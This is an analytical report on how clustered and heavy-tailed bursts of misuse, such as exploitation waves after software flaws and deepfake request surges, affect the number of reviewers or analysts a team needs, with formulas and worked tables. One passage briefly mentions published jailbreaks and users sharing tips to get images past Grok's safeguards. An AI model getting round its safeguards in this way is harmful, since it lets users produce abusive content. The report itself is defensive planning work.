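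The number of attackers grew over more than a week. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack reports from servers running its software, counted about 500 attacking addresses a day at first, about 5,000 two days later and more than 10,000 on December 11. CrowdSec's *React2Shell Now Among the Most Exploited Vulnerabilities Worldwide (Part 2)* attributes the growth to a change in who was attacking. Skilled intruders first wrote their own code and attacked banks and healthcare institutions, which soon repaired their systems. Automated campaigns then attacked small websites, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. A security team protecting small sites would have been far too small by the second week if it had sized its response to the first day's traffic.

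The fourth burst shows most clearly how much a burst's size depends on what is counted. On November 5, 2026, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to servers remotely, published a fix for a flaw that let attackers into certain accounts without the right password. In the next day and a half, decoy servers that GreyNoise runs to record attacks received 8.46 million connection probes, 5.58 million attempts to start an OpenSSH session and only 54 possible attempts to use the flaw, according to GreyNoise's *SSHole (CVE-2026-123158) Activity 2026* (2026). None of the 54 had demonstrably succeeded by then. Most of the probes were probably routine, because automated programs constantly look for such servers.

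Reports of how fast the attackers moved differ for the same reason. Markovic (2026), in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*, reports that exploitation began within nine hours of disclosure. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) puts the first exploitation of its own sensors at about 40 hours after the fix. The nine-hour figure fits GreyNoise's first possible attempt, which came after eight hours, and the 40-hour figure fits its first confirmed success.

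### What sets off a burst

Of the triggers for bursts of misuse, published flaws have the best data. Of 332 exploited flaws in CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), attackers used 36% within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Both sets of figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited.

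CrowdSec's 332 flaws cover 21 months, so more than once a week, attackers began targeting a flaw within a day of its publication. Few of these cases grew into anything like the React wave. A security team therefore can't call in extra staff for every new flaw. It needs to judge which ones matter, for example by checking how many of its systems run the affected software and whether working attack code is public.

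A published jailbreak (a prompt that gets round an AI model's safeguards) probably works in much the same way, because anyone can copy it. Public measurements are scarce. Indicator reported that Telegram users exchanged tips on getting convincing images during the Grok wave, but nobody seems to have counted how many people used the tips.

News events give the least warning, and they don't have to be violent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked a 4chan forum where people ask others to make images. After the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against non-consensual intimate images, the number of posts rose above a comparison series built from other forums, then returned to its earlier trend around May 19. In a sample of the posts, 86% requested sexual deepfakes. The evidence linking the rise to the law is fairly weak (p = 0.10). Still,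 publicity about a ban might well make some people aware that the banned activity is possible, or prompt them to hurry.

A company can foresee its own releases of new models and features more easily than any other trigger. X knew when it would introduce photo editing and could have had more moderators ready, but it could hardly have planned for Musk's post in the same way. The two came two days apart, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the rise each caused.

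Imitation can also keep a burst going. Every altered photo that Grok posted publicly showed other users that the request worked. Some bursts have no visible public trigger. In one week of November 2026, GreyNoise saw 16 or 17 IP addresses attack each of five flaws in a model of ASUS router on only one day. It seems more likely that one operator rented the machines than that 17 people acted independently.

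Common triggers and contagion tend to occur together. After the Christchurch attack, television channels and websites showed parts of the video, a common trigger that led many viewers to separately record and share them. People who received a copy also passed it on, which is contagion. The disclosure of the React flaw prompted many attackers to act at once, and some of them may have used hijacked servers to attack others.

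Fast review prevents further cases only when cases spread by contagion. If a moderator removes a copied video before anyone shares it, it produces no further copies. But if a thousand people have seen the same news report, removing one person's post does little to stop the other 999 from posting. So when outside triggers explain part of the clustering, as in the fits by Boumezoued and colleagues, a model that ignores them will overestimate how much future work fast review saves.

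### Bursts and lasting rises

While arrivals are climbing, a planner often can't tell a burst from a permanent increase. The 4chan requests returned to trend, so a temporary measure would have been enough. But Hackmageddon's count of publicly reported attacks rose from 1,310 in 2018 to 2,649 in 2022, and a team whose workload grew at a similar rate would have needed permanent staff.

Growth of this kind can look like clustering. Boumezoued and colleagues found a correlation of 91% between the number of attacks in one month and the next, and took it as a sign that attacks cluster. A series that doubles over four years would show a high correlation even if every attack were independent, because the late months would all be busier than the early ones.

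Lasting rises may also reflect changes in reporting. Researchers had analysed 600 hacking breaches in one public database for 2005 to April 2017, and the next two years added more than 1,000. *Dynamic cyber risk estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (2021) leaves open whether hacking had become more common or companies more willing to disclose it. Similarly, the number of published software flaws reached 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock, which attributes part of the growth to a rule change that lets more organisations register flaws. Somebody still has to read the extra reports, so workload can rise even when misuse hasn't.

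### Rhythm, duplicates and new detection rules

Much of this burstiness may not come from bursts of misuse. Activity drops at night when people sleep, one incident produces many records, and counts jump when someone switches on a new detection rule.

A daily rhythm could explain the index of dispersion for the university's alerts as a whole, but it explains little of the index for critical alerts. Suppose the arrival rate rises and falls smoothly every day between zero and twice its mean, which is about as strong as a smooth rhythm can get. The index is then 1 plus half the mean count. For all alerts that gives about 2,155, more than the measured 1,775, though such a rhythm could not explain the minute with 104,720 alerts. For critical alerts it gives 3.8, while the measured index is 36. Planners can handle a daily rhythm with ordinary shift schedules, and they should remove it from the data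 before estimating how much spare capacity bursts require.

Duplicates could account for most of the rest, as the example of 36 alerts per incident shows. They don't explain the React wave as well. Cloudflare received nearly 1,000 matching requests an hour from the average address, so the raw count of 582 million says little about the number of attackers. But the peak doesn't flatten when Cloudflare counts addresses instead. The busiest hour had 4.6 times the average number of addresses and only 3.6 times the average number of requests. (One attacker can use many addresses, so this doesn't remove every duplicate.)

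A new detection rule affects the recorded start of a burst more than its later course. Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the React flaw within hours of its disclosure on December 3, before CrowdSec had a rule that could count them. CrowdSec added its rule on December 4 and recorded the first attack 14 hours later. A first-day jump in such data may therefore show only that counting has started. The growth from 500 to 10,000 addresses a day came later, so the new rule can't have caused it.

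The sceptic can also point out that some attempts aren't misuse. Several of the programs that sent the most requests to Cloudflare identified themselves as security scanners. Microsoft found that most successful uses of the flaw came from red teams, who test a system's security by attacking it with the owner's permission.

An analyst may still have to open an alert to learn that a red team caused it. Duplicates and false alarms add to the load whenever the system opens a separate case for each, as Facebook's did for two reports on the same post. For staffing, the relevant index is therefore the one for cases entering the queue, after software has grouped duplicates and the planner has removed the daily and weekly pattern. A team can calculate it from its own records, using periods about as long as its turnaround target. Logging the date of every major flaw, product release and news event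 also helps, because without those dates the team can't distinguish a common trigger from contagion.

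## How much headroom does clustered misuse require?

The square-root rule uses √load as the standard deviation of the load, which is right only when cases arrive independently. When they cluster, the variance is larger, and the rule takes a more general form:

staff = load + β√variance

The variance here is the variance in the number of reviewers who would be busy if no case had to wait. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) and *Staffing for Many-Server Systems Facing Non-Standard Arrival Processes* (Heemskerk, Mandjes and Mathijsen, 2020) both base their staffing rules on this form.

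### From the index of dispersion to a number of reviewers

Suppose every review takes exactly ten minutes. If nobody waits, the reviewers who are busy at noon are working on the cases that arrived since 11:50. The number of busy reviewers therefore equals the number of arrivals in the past ten minutes, and its variance is the load times the index of dispersion for ten-minute counts. (Hong and colleagues state this for exponentially distributed review times, but with clustered arrivals it is exact only for fixed ones.) For a load of 100 and β = 2, this gives:

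| Index of dispersion | Standard deviation | Reviewers | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 120 | 20% |
| 4 | 20 | 140 | 40% |
| 25 | 50 | 200 | 100% |

The margin grows with the square root of the index, so it is five times as large at an index of 25 as at an index of 1. Critical alerts at the US university had an index of 36, which would make the margin six times as large if analysts opened every alert separately and spent a minute on each.

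Large teams still need proportionally less headroom as long as the index stays the same. At an index of 25, a load of 10,000 needs 11,000 reviewers, which is only 10% headroom.

As with Poisson arrivals, a real team does slightly worse than the formula implies, so Heemskerk and colleagues recommend a somewhat higher β than the normal distribution gives. In one simulation by Hong and colleagues, with a load of 100 and a target of 5% of cases waiting, this correction raised the margin from 37 reviewers to 47.

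### Self-exciting arrivals

A Hawkes process can produce an index as high as 25. It is equivalent to a branching process in which each independent case starts a cluster. Every case directly sets off a Poisson-distributed number of further cases, with mean m, the branching ratio. According to *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020), this ratio is also the share of all cases that earlier cases set off. At m = 0.8, four out of five cases are follow-ups.

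Over a long period, almost every cluster falls wholly inside or wholly outside the period. The count is then the sum of a Poisson number of independent cluster sizes. Its mean is the expected number of clusters times the average cluster size, and its variance is the expected number of clusters times the average squared size. Dividing the variance by the mean gives an index equal to the average squared size over the average size.

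The average size is 1/(1 − m). Call the average squared size q. After the first case, a cluster consists of a Poisson number of smaller clusters, m on average, and each has the same size distribution as the whole. The variance of the cluster size is therefore mq. An average square is always the variance plus the square of the mean, so q = mq + 1/(1 − m)², which gives q = 1/(1 − m)³. Dividing by the average size gives the long-run index:

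index = 1/(1 − m)²

The index is 4 at m = 0.5, 25 at m = 0.8 and 100 at m = 0.9. The margin grows in proportion to the square root of the index, which equals the average cluster size, 1/(1 − m). At m = 0.8 the average cluster has five cases, and the team needs five times the Poisson margin.

Cluster sizes vary greatly. *Steady-State Analysis and Online Learning for Queues with Hawkes Arrivals* (Chen and Hong, 2023) gives the formula for their distribution. Under that formula, when m = 0.8, 45% of clusters contain a single case, but a few large ones raise the average to five. A case picked at random belongs to a cluster of 25 on average.

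This unevenness makes the normal approximation less accurate. At m = 0.8 and a load of 100, only about 20 clusters start during one review time. The imaginary team would need more than 200 reviewers about 4% of the time, compared with 2.3% under the normal curve. It would need about 227 reviewers to bring that down to 2.3%.

The variance of arrivals matters for staffing, whatever causes the clustering. Boumezoued and colleagues estimated a branching ratio of 0.61 without published flaws as triggers and 0.36 with them, which give dispersion indices of 6.6 and 2.4. The lower index leaves out the clustering that the flaws cause, but reviewers have to handle those cases too. Measuring the variance directly is therefore safer than calculating it from the branching ratio m.

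### When reviews are shorter than clusters

The long-run index overstates the margin when reviews are short compared with the length of a cluster, because reviewers finish the early cases before the later ones arrive. The next table assumes a load of 100, β = 2, m = 0.8 and an average delay of one minute between a case and each case it directly sets off.

| Average review time | Index over one review time | Reviewers if review times are fixed | Reviewers if review times vary |
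|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.2 | 136 | 135 |
| 10 minutes | 14.6 | 176 | 160 |
| 1 hour | 23.0 | 196 | 170 |
| 1 day | 24.9 | 200 | 172 |

The last column assumes exponentially distributed review times. It comes from solving the equations for the number of busy servers in *Infinite-server queues with Hawkes input* (Koops, Saxena and colleagues, 2018). When review times vary, cases that arrive together finish at different times, so less of the cluster is under review at any later moment. Fixed review times are therefore the cautious assumption when clusters are brief.

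The smaller margin for one-minute reviews doesn't guarantee short waits. A cluster at m = 0.8 can last many minutes, so if arrivals exceed the team's capacity, they may do so for the length of many reviews, and a queue can build up.

### How much the order of arrivals matters

Chen and Hong simulated a single-server queue and searched for the capacity, in cases per unit of time, that minimised total cost, defined as half the square of the capacity plus half the average amount of unfinished work. They raised m while lowering the background rate to keep average arrivals at 2 per unit of time.

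For comparison, they took a long record of the simulated arrivals and randomly shuffled the gaps between consecutive arrivals. The shuffled record has exactly the same gaps, but short ones no longer tend to follow one another.

| Branching ratio m | Best capacity, clustered | Headroom | Best capacity, shuffled | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.61 | 31% | 2.61 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 45% | 2.74 | 37% |
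| 0.8 | 3.70 | 85% | 3.03 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 4.62 | 131% | 3.40 | 70% |

The best capacity rises by 2.01 between m = 0 and m = 0.9. Uneven gaps alone account for 0.79 of this, since that much of the rise remains when the gaps are shuffled. The other 1.22, or 61%, comes from the order of the gaps. A planner who measures only how much the gaps vary and uses that figure in Kingman's approximation would miss this larger part.

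The headroom percentages depend on the assumed costs. At m = 0, where the best capacity can be worked out by hand, doubling the cost of unfinished work raises it from 2.61 to 2.84. The percentages also apply to one server with few arrivals, so a large team at m = 0.9 wouldn't necessarily need 131% headroom.

In a second test, Chen and Hong kept the background rate at 1 and raised total arrivals from 5 to 105 by increasing m from 0.8 to 0.991. Each unit of capacity now cost 2, and each unit of unfinished work cost 0.1. At an arrival rate of 105, the best capacity was 166.4 for clustered arrivals (58% headroom) and 109 for shuffled ones (4%). Arrivals grew 21-fold, but the spare capacity needed for clustered arrivals grew 53-fold, from 1.16 to 61.4. The larger system therefore needed proportionally more headroom than the smaller one, whereas the square-root rule predicts that it would need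 proportionally less.

The test is an extreme case because all the growth comes from contagion. When a platform grows by attracting more people who act independently, its background rate rises but m and the index stay the same. The margin therefore still grows with the square root of the load, but from a higher starting point. Chen and Hong leave open which rule is right when m rises towards 1.

### When larger teams gain less

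A constant index means that the variance grows in proportion to the mean. In many services it grows faster. Taylor's law, which the ecologist L. R. Taylor found in counts of animals, describes this with a power:

variance ∝ mean^(1+α)

The exponent α usually lies between 0 and 1. Hong and colleagues tested the law on calls to New York City's 311 line, which handles non-emergency requests. They divided the day into 144 ten-minute periods and calculated the mean and variance of the calls in each one over 96 weekdays. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 1.21, so α is about 0.21. If λ is the offered load, their staffing rule is

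staff = λ + βλ^((1+α)/2)

At α = 0 this is the square-root rule, and at α = 1 the margin is a fixed percentage of the load. (β now also includes a constant that depends on how variable the team's arrivals are.) Suppose a team needs 40% headroom at a load of 25. As it grows, it needs:

| Offered load | α = 0 | α = 0.21 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 23% | 28% | 40% |
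| 400 | 10% | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 4% | 6% | 13% | 40% |

If the same law holds after a merger, combining four equal teams cuts the total margin by 50% at α = 0, 42% at α = 0.21, 29% at α = 0.5 and 0% at α = 1. The 311 data can't show whether the law holds after a merger, because they compare busy and quiet times at one call centre.

The case α = 1 arises when one random factor multiplies the whole arrival rate. Call the factor G, with an average of 1. On a day when the news makes every kind of report 20% more common, G is 1.2. If G stays the same for at least one review time, the variance of the load is

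λ + λ² × variance of G

Suppose G has a standard deviation of 0.2. A load of 100 then has a variance of 500 and needs 145 reviewers at β = 2. A load of 2,500 has a variance of 252,500 and needs 3,505 reviewers, or 40% headroom, compared with 4% for Poisson arrivals. A larger team averages out the independent variation but not the variation in G, which affects all its cases at once. Headroom therefore never falls below β times the standard deviation of G, here 2 × 0.2 = 40%. Adding a fixed percentage is the right rule for a large team in this case, although van Leeuwaarden and colleagues found it wasteful for large teams with Poisson arrivals.

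Hong and colleagues also simulated what happens when a growing team uses the wrong rule. They generated arrivals with α = 0.5, fitted each rule to a small system and applied it to larger ones. The target was for 5% of cases to wait.

| Offered load | Square-root rule | Share that waits | Fixed-percentage rule | Share that waits | Rule with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 34 | about 30% | 36 | about 20% | 42 |
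| 100 | 117 | about 40% | 141 | about 10% | 147 |
| 400 | 433 | about 50% | 564 | about 0% | 532 |

Their rule stayed close to 5% throughout, as expected, because the arrivals came from the model it was based on. In a harder test with real data, they fitted the rule to 311 calls at night and applied it to the whole day in later months. It stayed near a 5% target for most of the day and did better than the alternatives. The data didn't include call lengths, so they assumed an average of ten minutes.

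In the 311 data, α mattered less than how quickly busy spells fade. Hong and colleagues compared models by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which a difference of 10 points is strong evidence. A model with fading busy spells and α = 0 came within 19 points of the best model. A model with α but busy spells that never fade was about 19,000 points worse. So a team that stays roughly the same size can probably ignore α if it measures the variance over the right period.

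### Cases that arrive in batches

Sometimes many cases arrive at the same moment. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies this for a centre whose staff remotely help self-driving cars. When a car gets into a situation it can't handle, software simulates how the scene might develop and sends many versions to human operators at once. A security company may face a similar burst of cases when attackers start using a flaw in software that many of its clients run.

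Daw and colleagues studied what happens when batches and the team both grow but batches arrive no more often. The number of cases in the system, divided by the batch size, comes to behave like the water level in a reservoir, which jumps with each storm and drains in between. The jumps in this ratio don't shrink as batches grow, so the number of reviewers needed, including the reserve, grows in proportion to the batch size.

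For example, suppose reviews take a fixed time and an average of four batches of 25 cases arrive, independently of one another, during each review time. The load is 100, the index is 25, and the team needs 200 reviewers at β = 2. There are two ways for the load to double:

| Change | Offered load | Reviewers | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 50 instead of 25 | 200 | 400 | 100% |
| Eight batches per review time instead of four | 200 | 341 | 71% |

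A security company that doubles its number of clients may match the first row. The company's growth doesn't make software developers publish flaws more often, but each flaw can now affect twice as many clients. The company would gain the usual advantage of size only if its new clients ran different software.

The team also has to decide whether reviewers should start every case in a batch at once. With 200 reviewers, about 5% of batches in this example would arrive when fewer than 25 reviewers were free. Adding 25 more reviewers would reduce that to about 2%. These figures leave out cases still waiting from earlier batches, so the real shares would be somewhat higher.

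### Choosing a rule from a team's own counts

A team can choose between these rules with several months of records of cases entering the queue, after software has grouped duplicates.

1. **Choose a window.** If reviewers have to start cases at once, count arrivals in windows as long as an average review. If the turnaround target is much longer than a review, use windows as long as the target.
2. **Remove the predictable pattern.** Calculate the mean and variance separately for each slot in the week, such as Mondays from 10:00 to 10:10.
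3. **Calculate the index.** Divide the variance by the mean in each slot and average the results. With 100 windows in a slot, independent arrivals usually give an index between 0.7 and 1.3. If the average is clearly above 1, use the variance in place of the load under the square root.
4. **Check how the variance grows.** Plot the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the mean for all slots. If the slope is near 1, the margin can grow with the square root of the load. If it is near 2, keep the same percentage of headroom as the team grows. For a slope in between, subtract 1 to get α and use the rule of Hong and colleagues.
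5. **Test the result on later months.** Count how often the load would have exceeded the planned team, and raise β if that happened too often.

For a long turnaround target, the number of reviewers is

(mean count + β × standard deviation of the count) × review time / window

If no more work arrives in any window than the team can do in that time, no case has to wait longer than one window for its review to start. Suppose 9,600 cases arrive a day, reviews take 15 minutes and reviewers have 24 hours to decide each case. The load is again 100. With β = 2, the team needs 102 reviewers if daily counts have an index of 1, 110 if the index is 25, and 125 if it is 150. A daily index of 25 requires 10% headroom, but the same index over one review time requires 100% if reviews have to start at once. A long target lets reviewers spread a brief cluster over the whole day. It helps much less if the busy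 spell lasts several days.

To find out how long busy spells last, the team can recalculate the index with windows two, four and eight times as long. If the index levels off, most clusters are shorter than the window. If it keeps rising, busy windows tend to follow one another, and the backlog from one will still be there when the next begins. In that case, the team should plan for the whole busy spell as a temporary rise in load.

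Longer windows also mean fewer observations. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) illustrates this tradeoff with simulated data. It uses about 4,500 windows, each 20 times as long as the average delay between a case and those it sets off. Even at that length, the estimates of m are slightly too low. When the true m is 0.8, the index is 19 instead of 25, which gives an estimated m of 0.77.

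Finally, the team should recalculate the index without the busiest window. If the result changes a great deal, the variance depends mostly on one extreme event, which can happen when bursts have a heavy tail. Any margin based on that variance could then be far too small for the next such event.

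## What changes when bursts are heavy-tailed?

When bursts are heavy-tailed, the variance in past records is not a reliable guide to how much spare capacity a team needs. Extra capacity still helps, but how much it helps depends on whether a single source of misuse can overload the team or several must be active at once.

### Power-law tails

Burst sizes have a power-law tail with index ν (nu) if, for large x, the chance of a burst of more than x cases is proportional to x^(−ν). At ν = 1.5, a burst of more than 1,000 cases is about 32 times rarer than one of more than 100, and a burst of more than 10,000 is about 32 times rarer than one of more than 1,000. The tail of a normal distribution falls off much faster. If a load is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, a load above 140 is about 700 times rarer than one above 120, and a load above 160 is about 32,000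 times rarer than one above 140.

The variance weights each burst by the square of its size. At ν = 1.5, bursts ten times as large each count 100 times as much but are only 32 times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about three times as much to the variance as the range below it. The sum grows without limit, so the variance is infinite, as it is for any ν up to 2. *Buffer occupancy asymptotics in rate proportional sharing networks with heterogeneous long-tailed inputs* (2014) reserves the term "heavy-tailed" for these cases.

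A planner can always calculate a variance from a finite record, but the result depends on the record's length. The largest of n bursts is typically around n^(1/ν) times the smallest, and its square makes up much of the sum of squares, so the calculated variance tends to grow as n^(2/ν − 1). At ν = 1.5, the variance typically doubles when the record contains eight times as many bursts. If the margin is proportional to the standard deviation, a team that used 16 years of records instead of two would then get a margin about 41% larger, even if the misuse had not changed.

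Some misuse seems to have an even heavier tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, searched cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organisations, and found more than 150. A power law was a plausible fit to the number of victims per event. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to a ν of about 0.7 to 0.85. When ν is below 1, even the mean event size is infinite, unless something limits how large an event can be. This is worrying for a security company because the number of clients hit by one event determines how many cases its analysts receive at once.

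### One queue and one large burst

For a single queue, Borst (2023), in *Heavy Loads and Heavy Tails*, gives the chance of a very large backlog when bursts arrive independently and their sizes have a power-law tail with ν above 1:

chance of a backlog above x ≈ constant × load/(capacity − load) × x^(1−ν)

The share of time with a backlog above x scales roughly as x^(1 − ν), not x^(−ν), because larger bursts also take longer to clear. Bursts larger than x start at a rate proportional to x^(−ν), and each keeps the backlog high for a time roughly proportional to x. Multiplying this rate by this duration gives the share of time.

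Capacity affects only the factor in front, load/(capacity − load). If arrivals average 900 cases an hour, raising capacity from 1,000 to 1,200 an hour reduces this factor from 9 to 3, so every large backlog becomes a third as likely, whether it is 10,000 cases or a million. With light-tailed bursts, extra capacity also makes the chance of a backlog larger than x fall faster as x grows, so the benefit is greatest for the largest backlogs.

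At ν = 1.5, the chance that the backlog exceeds x falls only as 1/√x. To cut the chance of exceeding the backlog limit to a third without adding capacity, a manager has to raise the limit ninefold. The average backlog is infinite whenever ν is 2 or less, so the average turnaround a team calculates from its records tends to keep rising as the records get longer.

### How many sources must be active at once

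Borst's formula assumes that a single burst can overload the queue, but many sources of misuse are too small to do that. For example, a team with spare capacity for 400 cases an hour can absorb a spam campaign that adds 200 an hour, however long it lasts.

*Exact Asymptotics for Fluid Queues Fed by Multiple Heavy-Tailed On-Off Flows* (Zwart, Borst and Mandjes, 2004) analyzes a queue fed by several heavy-tailed sources. Each source switches on and off independently, sends cases at a constant rate while active, and has active periods whose lengths follow a power law with index ν. If N* is the smallest number of active sources that overloads the queue while the others send at their average rates, the chance of a backlog above x falls as x^(−N*(ν−1)).

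At a random moment, the chance that a given source is in an active period lasting around x hours is roughly proportional to x^(1−ν). A backlog of order x requires N* such periods to overlap, and because the sources are independent, their chances multiply.

For example, suppose a team receives a steady 500 cases an hour, plus cases from ten sources that each send 200 an hour when active. Each source is active 5% of the time, so it averages 10 an hour and the total averages 600. When N sources are active for a long time, arrivals average

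500 + 200N + 10(10 − N) = 600 + 190N

Two active sources bring this to 980 and three bring it to 1,170, so it takes three to exceed a capacity of 1,000, and N* is 3. At ν = 1.5, the exponent is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 (leaving out the minus sign). Raising the capacity to 1,200 raises N* to 4 and the exponent to 2.

| Capacity per hour | Headroom over average load | Sources needed for overload | Exponent | How much rarer a tenfold larger backlog is |
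|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–790 | up to 32% | 1 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 790–980 | 32–63% | 2 | 1 | 10 times |
| 980–1,170 | 63–95% | 3 | 1.5 | 32 times |
| 1,170–1,360 | 95–127% | 4 | 2 | 100 times |
| above 2,500 | over 317% | no number is enough | none | no power law |

Adding capacity therefore improves safety in steps. Going from 1,000 to 1,160 cases an hour leaves the exponent at 1.5, while going from 1,160 to 1,180 raises it to 2. The steps are sharp only for very large backlogs, though. Adding capacity within a step still slows the backlog's growth. With three active sources, the backlog grows by 170 cases an hour at a capacity of 1,000 and by only 10 at 1,160. Going from 1,160 to 1,180 also reduces the time spent in overload from about 100 hours a year to about nine, because overload then requires four active sources instead of three.

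These results assume that the sources switch on independently. Suppose instead that an attack in the news switches all ten on together, still for 5% of the time. Each source behaves as before, and the average is still 600 cases an hour. But the ten now act as a single source of 2,000 an hour, so N* is 1 and the exponent is 0.5. Raising capacity from 1,000 to 1,200 makes a large backlog about 38% less likely, whatever the backlog's size, but no longer changes the exponent. Only a capacity above 2,500, enough for all ten sources at once, removes the heavy tail.

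A trigger that affects only a few sources does much of the same damage. If three of the ten always act together, those three alone can overload a team with a capacity of 1,000, and the exponent falls from 1.5 to 0.5. At a capacity of 1,200, overload takes those three plus one other source, so the exponent is 1 instead of 2. In general, Zwart and colleagues add up ν − 1 for each independent source in every combination that could overload the queue, and the lowest total determines the exponent. A planner can do something similar with a list of possible triggers and the number of cases an hour each might bring.

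The same counting applies when single cases are enormous, such as a break-in that takes an analyst months to investigate. *DynaSPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, 2026) defines spare capacity as the number of servers minus the average number that arriving work keeps busy. If spare capacity is below one, a single huge job can leave the other servers unable to keep up. A team of 25 analysts with enough work to keep 22.5 busy on average has a spare capacity of 2.5. It can assign two analysts to such investigations, but assigning a third leaves 22, which is too few for the remaining work.

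The order in which the team handles its work also matters. With more than one server to spare, the best policy for avoiding very long delays reserves one server for the largest job and has the others always take the job with the least work left. Li and colleagues extend this to teams with less spare capacity by giving the largest job nearly all of that capacity. Both policies assume that the team knows how long each job will take and can interrupt it without losing work, which is optimistic for investigations.

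### Capacity for long-range dependent arrivals

When there are too many small sources to count, a planner can use a formula for their combined traffic. Norros (1995), in *On the Use of Fractional Brownian Motion*, developed one for computer networks after measurements at the research company Bellcore showed that traffic was bursty over seconds, minutes and hours. In this model, the variance of the number of arrivals in a period of length t grows as t^(2H), where the Hurst parameter H lies between 0.5 and 1.

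At H = 0.5, the index of dispersion is the same for short and long periods. At higher values of H, arrivals are long-range dependent, which means that busy periods tend to follow one another over every time scale, and the index keeps rising as the period gets longer. At H = 0.8, it rises by about 52% each time the period doubles. In the self-exciting model, the index instead levels off if the delays between cases have a finite average. Heavy-tailed bursts are one possible cause of long-range dependence. Norros shows that if burst sizes have a tail index ν between 1 and 2, then H = (3 − ν)/2, which gives 0.75 for ν = 1.5.

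The capacity C that keeps the backlog below x for all but a share ε of the time is approximately

C = m + (κ√(−2 ln ε))^(1/H) × (am)^(1/(2H)) × x^(−(1−H)/H)

where m is the average number of arrivals per hour, a is the index of dispersion of hourly counts, and κ = H^H × (1 − H)^(1−H). Suppose a team receives 1,000 cases an hour on average, the index is 25, and the backlog may exceed its limit 1% of the time.

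| Backlog limit | Capacity at H = 0.5 | Capacity at H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 1,058 per hour | 1,214 per hour |
| 10,000 cases | 1,006 per hour | 1,120 per hour |

The two columns have the same average and the same hourly index, so a planner could not distinguish them using hourly counts alone. Keeping the backlog below 1,000 cases, or about an hour's work, requires 6% headroom at H = 0.5 but 21% at H = 0.8.

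Tolerating a larger backlog also saves much less capacity when H is high. Raising the backlog limit tenfold cuts spare capacity by 90% at H = 0.5 and by 44% at H = 0.8. To halve its spare capacity, a team must accept twice the backlog at H = 0.5 and 16 times at H = 0.8.

Larger teams still need proportionally less headroom if their added work comes from independent sources. With four times the arrivals and the same tolerated wait, the headroom at H = 0.8 falls from 21% to 9%.

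Rizk and Fidler (2009) note in *Statistical End-to-end Performance Bounds for Networks under Long Memory FBM Cross Traffic* that the backlog formula is exact only at H = 0.5. At higher values of H, it correctly gives how fast the probability of a backlog falls as the backlog becomes very large, but not the exact probability. Norros tested the formula on a 1989 Bellcore traffic trace. For the most part, the real traffic produced large backlogs more often than the formula predicts, so a capacity calculated from the formula may be too low.

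A second trace, of traffic between Bellcore and the outside world, fitted the model much worse. Norros suggests that the model fails when only a few sources are active or a few fast ones dominate. The backlog can then have a power-law tail, whereas the formula's tail eventually falls faster than any power. A burst set off by one news event is much more like the second trace, so the formula is probably a reasonable first estimate for everyday unevenness in a large queue but much too optimistic for the bursts that worry planners most.

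### Estimating a tail from a short record

The formula also needs a value for H, which is hard to measure. Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016), in *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks*, analysed attacks on 166 decoy internet addresses over five periods in 2010 and 2011. They found long-range dependence in four of the periods. In the fifth, changes in the average attack rate had produced a false sign of it. Six standard methods applied to the same 18-day period gave values of H from 0.59 to 0.97. In the example with a backlog limit of 1,000 cases, an H of 0.59 requires a capacity of 1,091 an hour (9% headroom), and an H of 0.97 requires 1,408 (41% headroom).

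The index ν is no easier to estimate. The usual method divides the number of bursts above some threshold by the sum of their values of ln(size/threshold). Suppose two years of records contain 20 bursts of more than 100 cases, and the logarithms add up to 10. The estimate of ν is then 2. At ten such bursts a year, the ten-year return level, the size exceeded once in ten years on average, is 1,000 cases.

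Then a burst of 3,000 cases arrives. Its logarithm is 3.4, so the estimate falls to 21/13.4, or 1.57, and the ten-year return level nearly doubles to about 1,950. This one event moves the estimate from the edge of finite variance to well below it. Even before the event, the 95% confidence interval for ν ran from about 1.1 to 2.9. Narrowing it to 0.2 on either side of the estimate would take nearly 400 bursts, or 38 years of records.

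Return levels calculated from real attacks have sometimes been badly wrong. *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (Zhan, Xu and Xu, 2016) fitted tails to hourly attack counts from five periods and forecast the level that attacks would exceed about once a day over the last five days of each. The forecasts passed a statistical test in three of the five periods. In the longest period, 80 days, they ranged from 40,000 to 46,000 attacks an hour, while the actual daily peaks ranged from 102,000 to 120,000. Part of the difficulty is that extreme hours cluster. The 96 most extreme hours of that period fell into 31 clusters, so the fit was based on about 31 separate episodes.

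When arrivals are long-range dependent, estimates of H improve slowly as the record gets longer. In *On the Maximum Workload of a Queue Fed by Fractional Brownian Motion* (Zeevi and Glynn, 2000), the error of one natural estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t), where t is the length of the record. Halving the error from a 1,000-hour record would take a record of roughly a million hours, or 114 years. Other estimators may do better, but a few months of data won't be enough to estimate H precisely.

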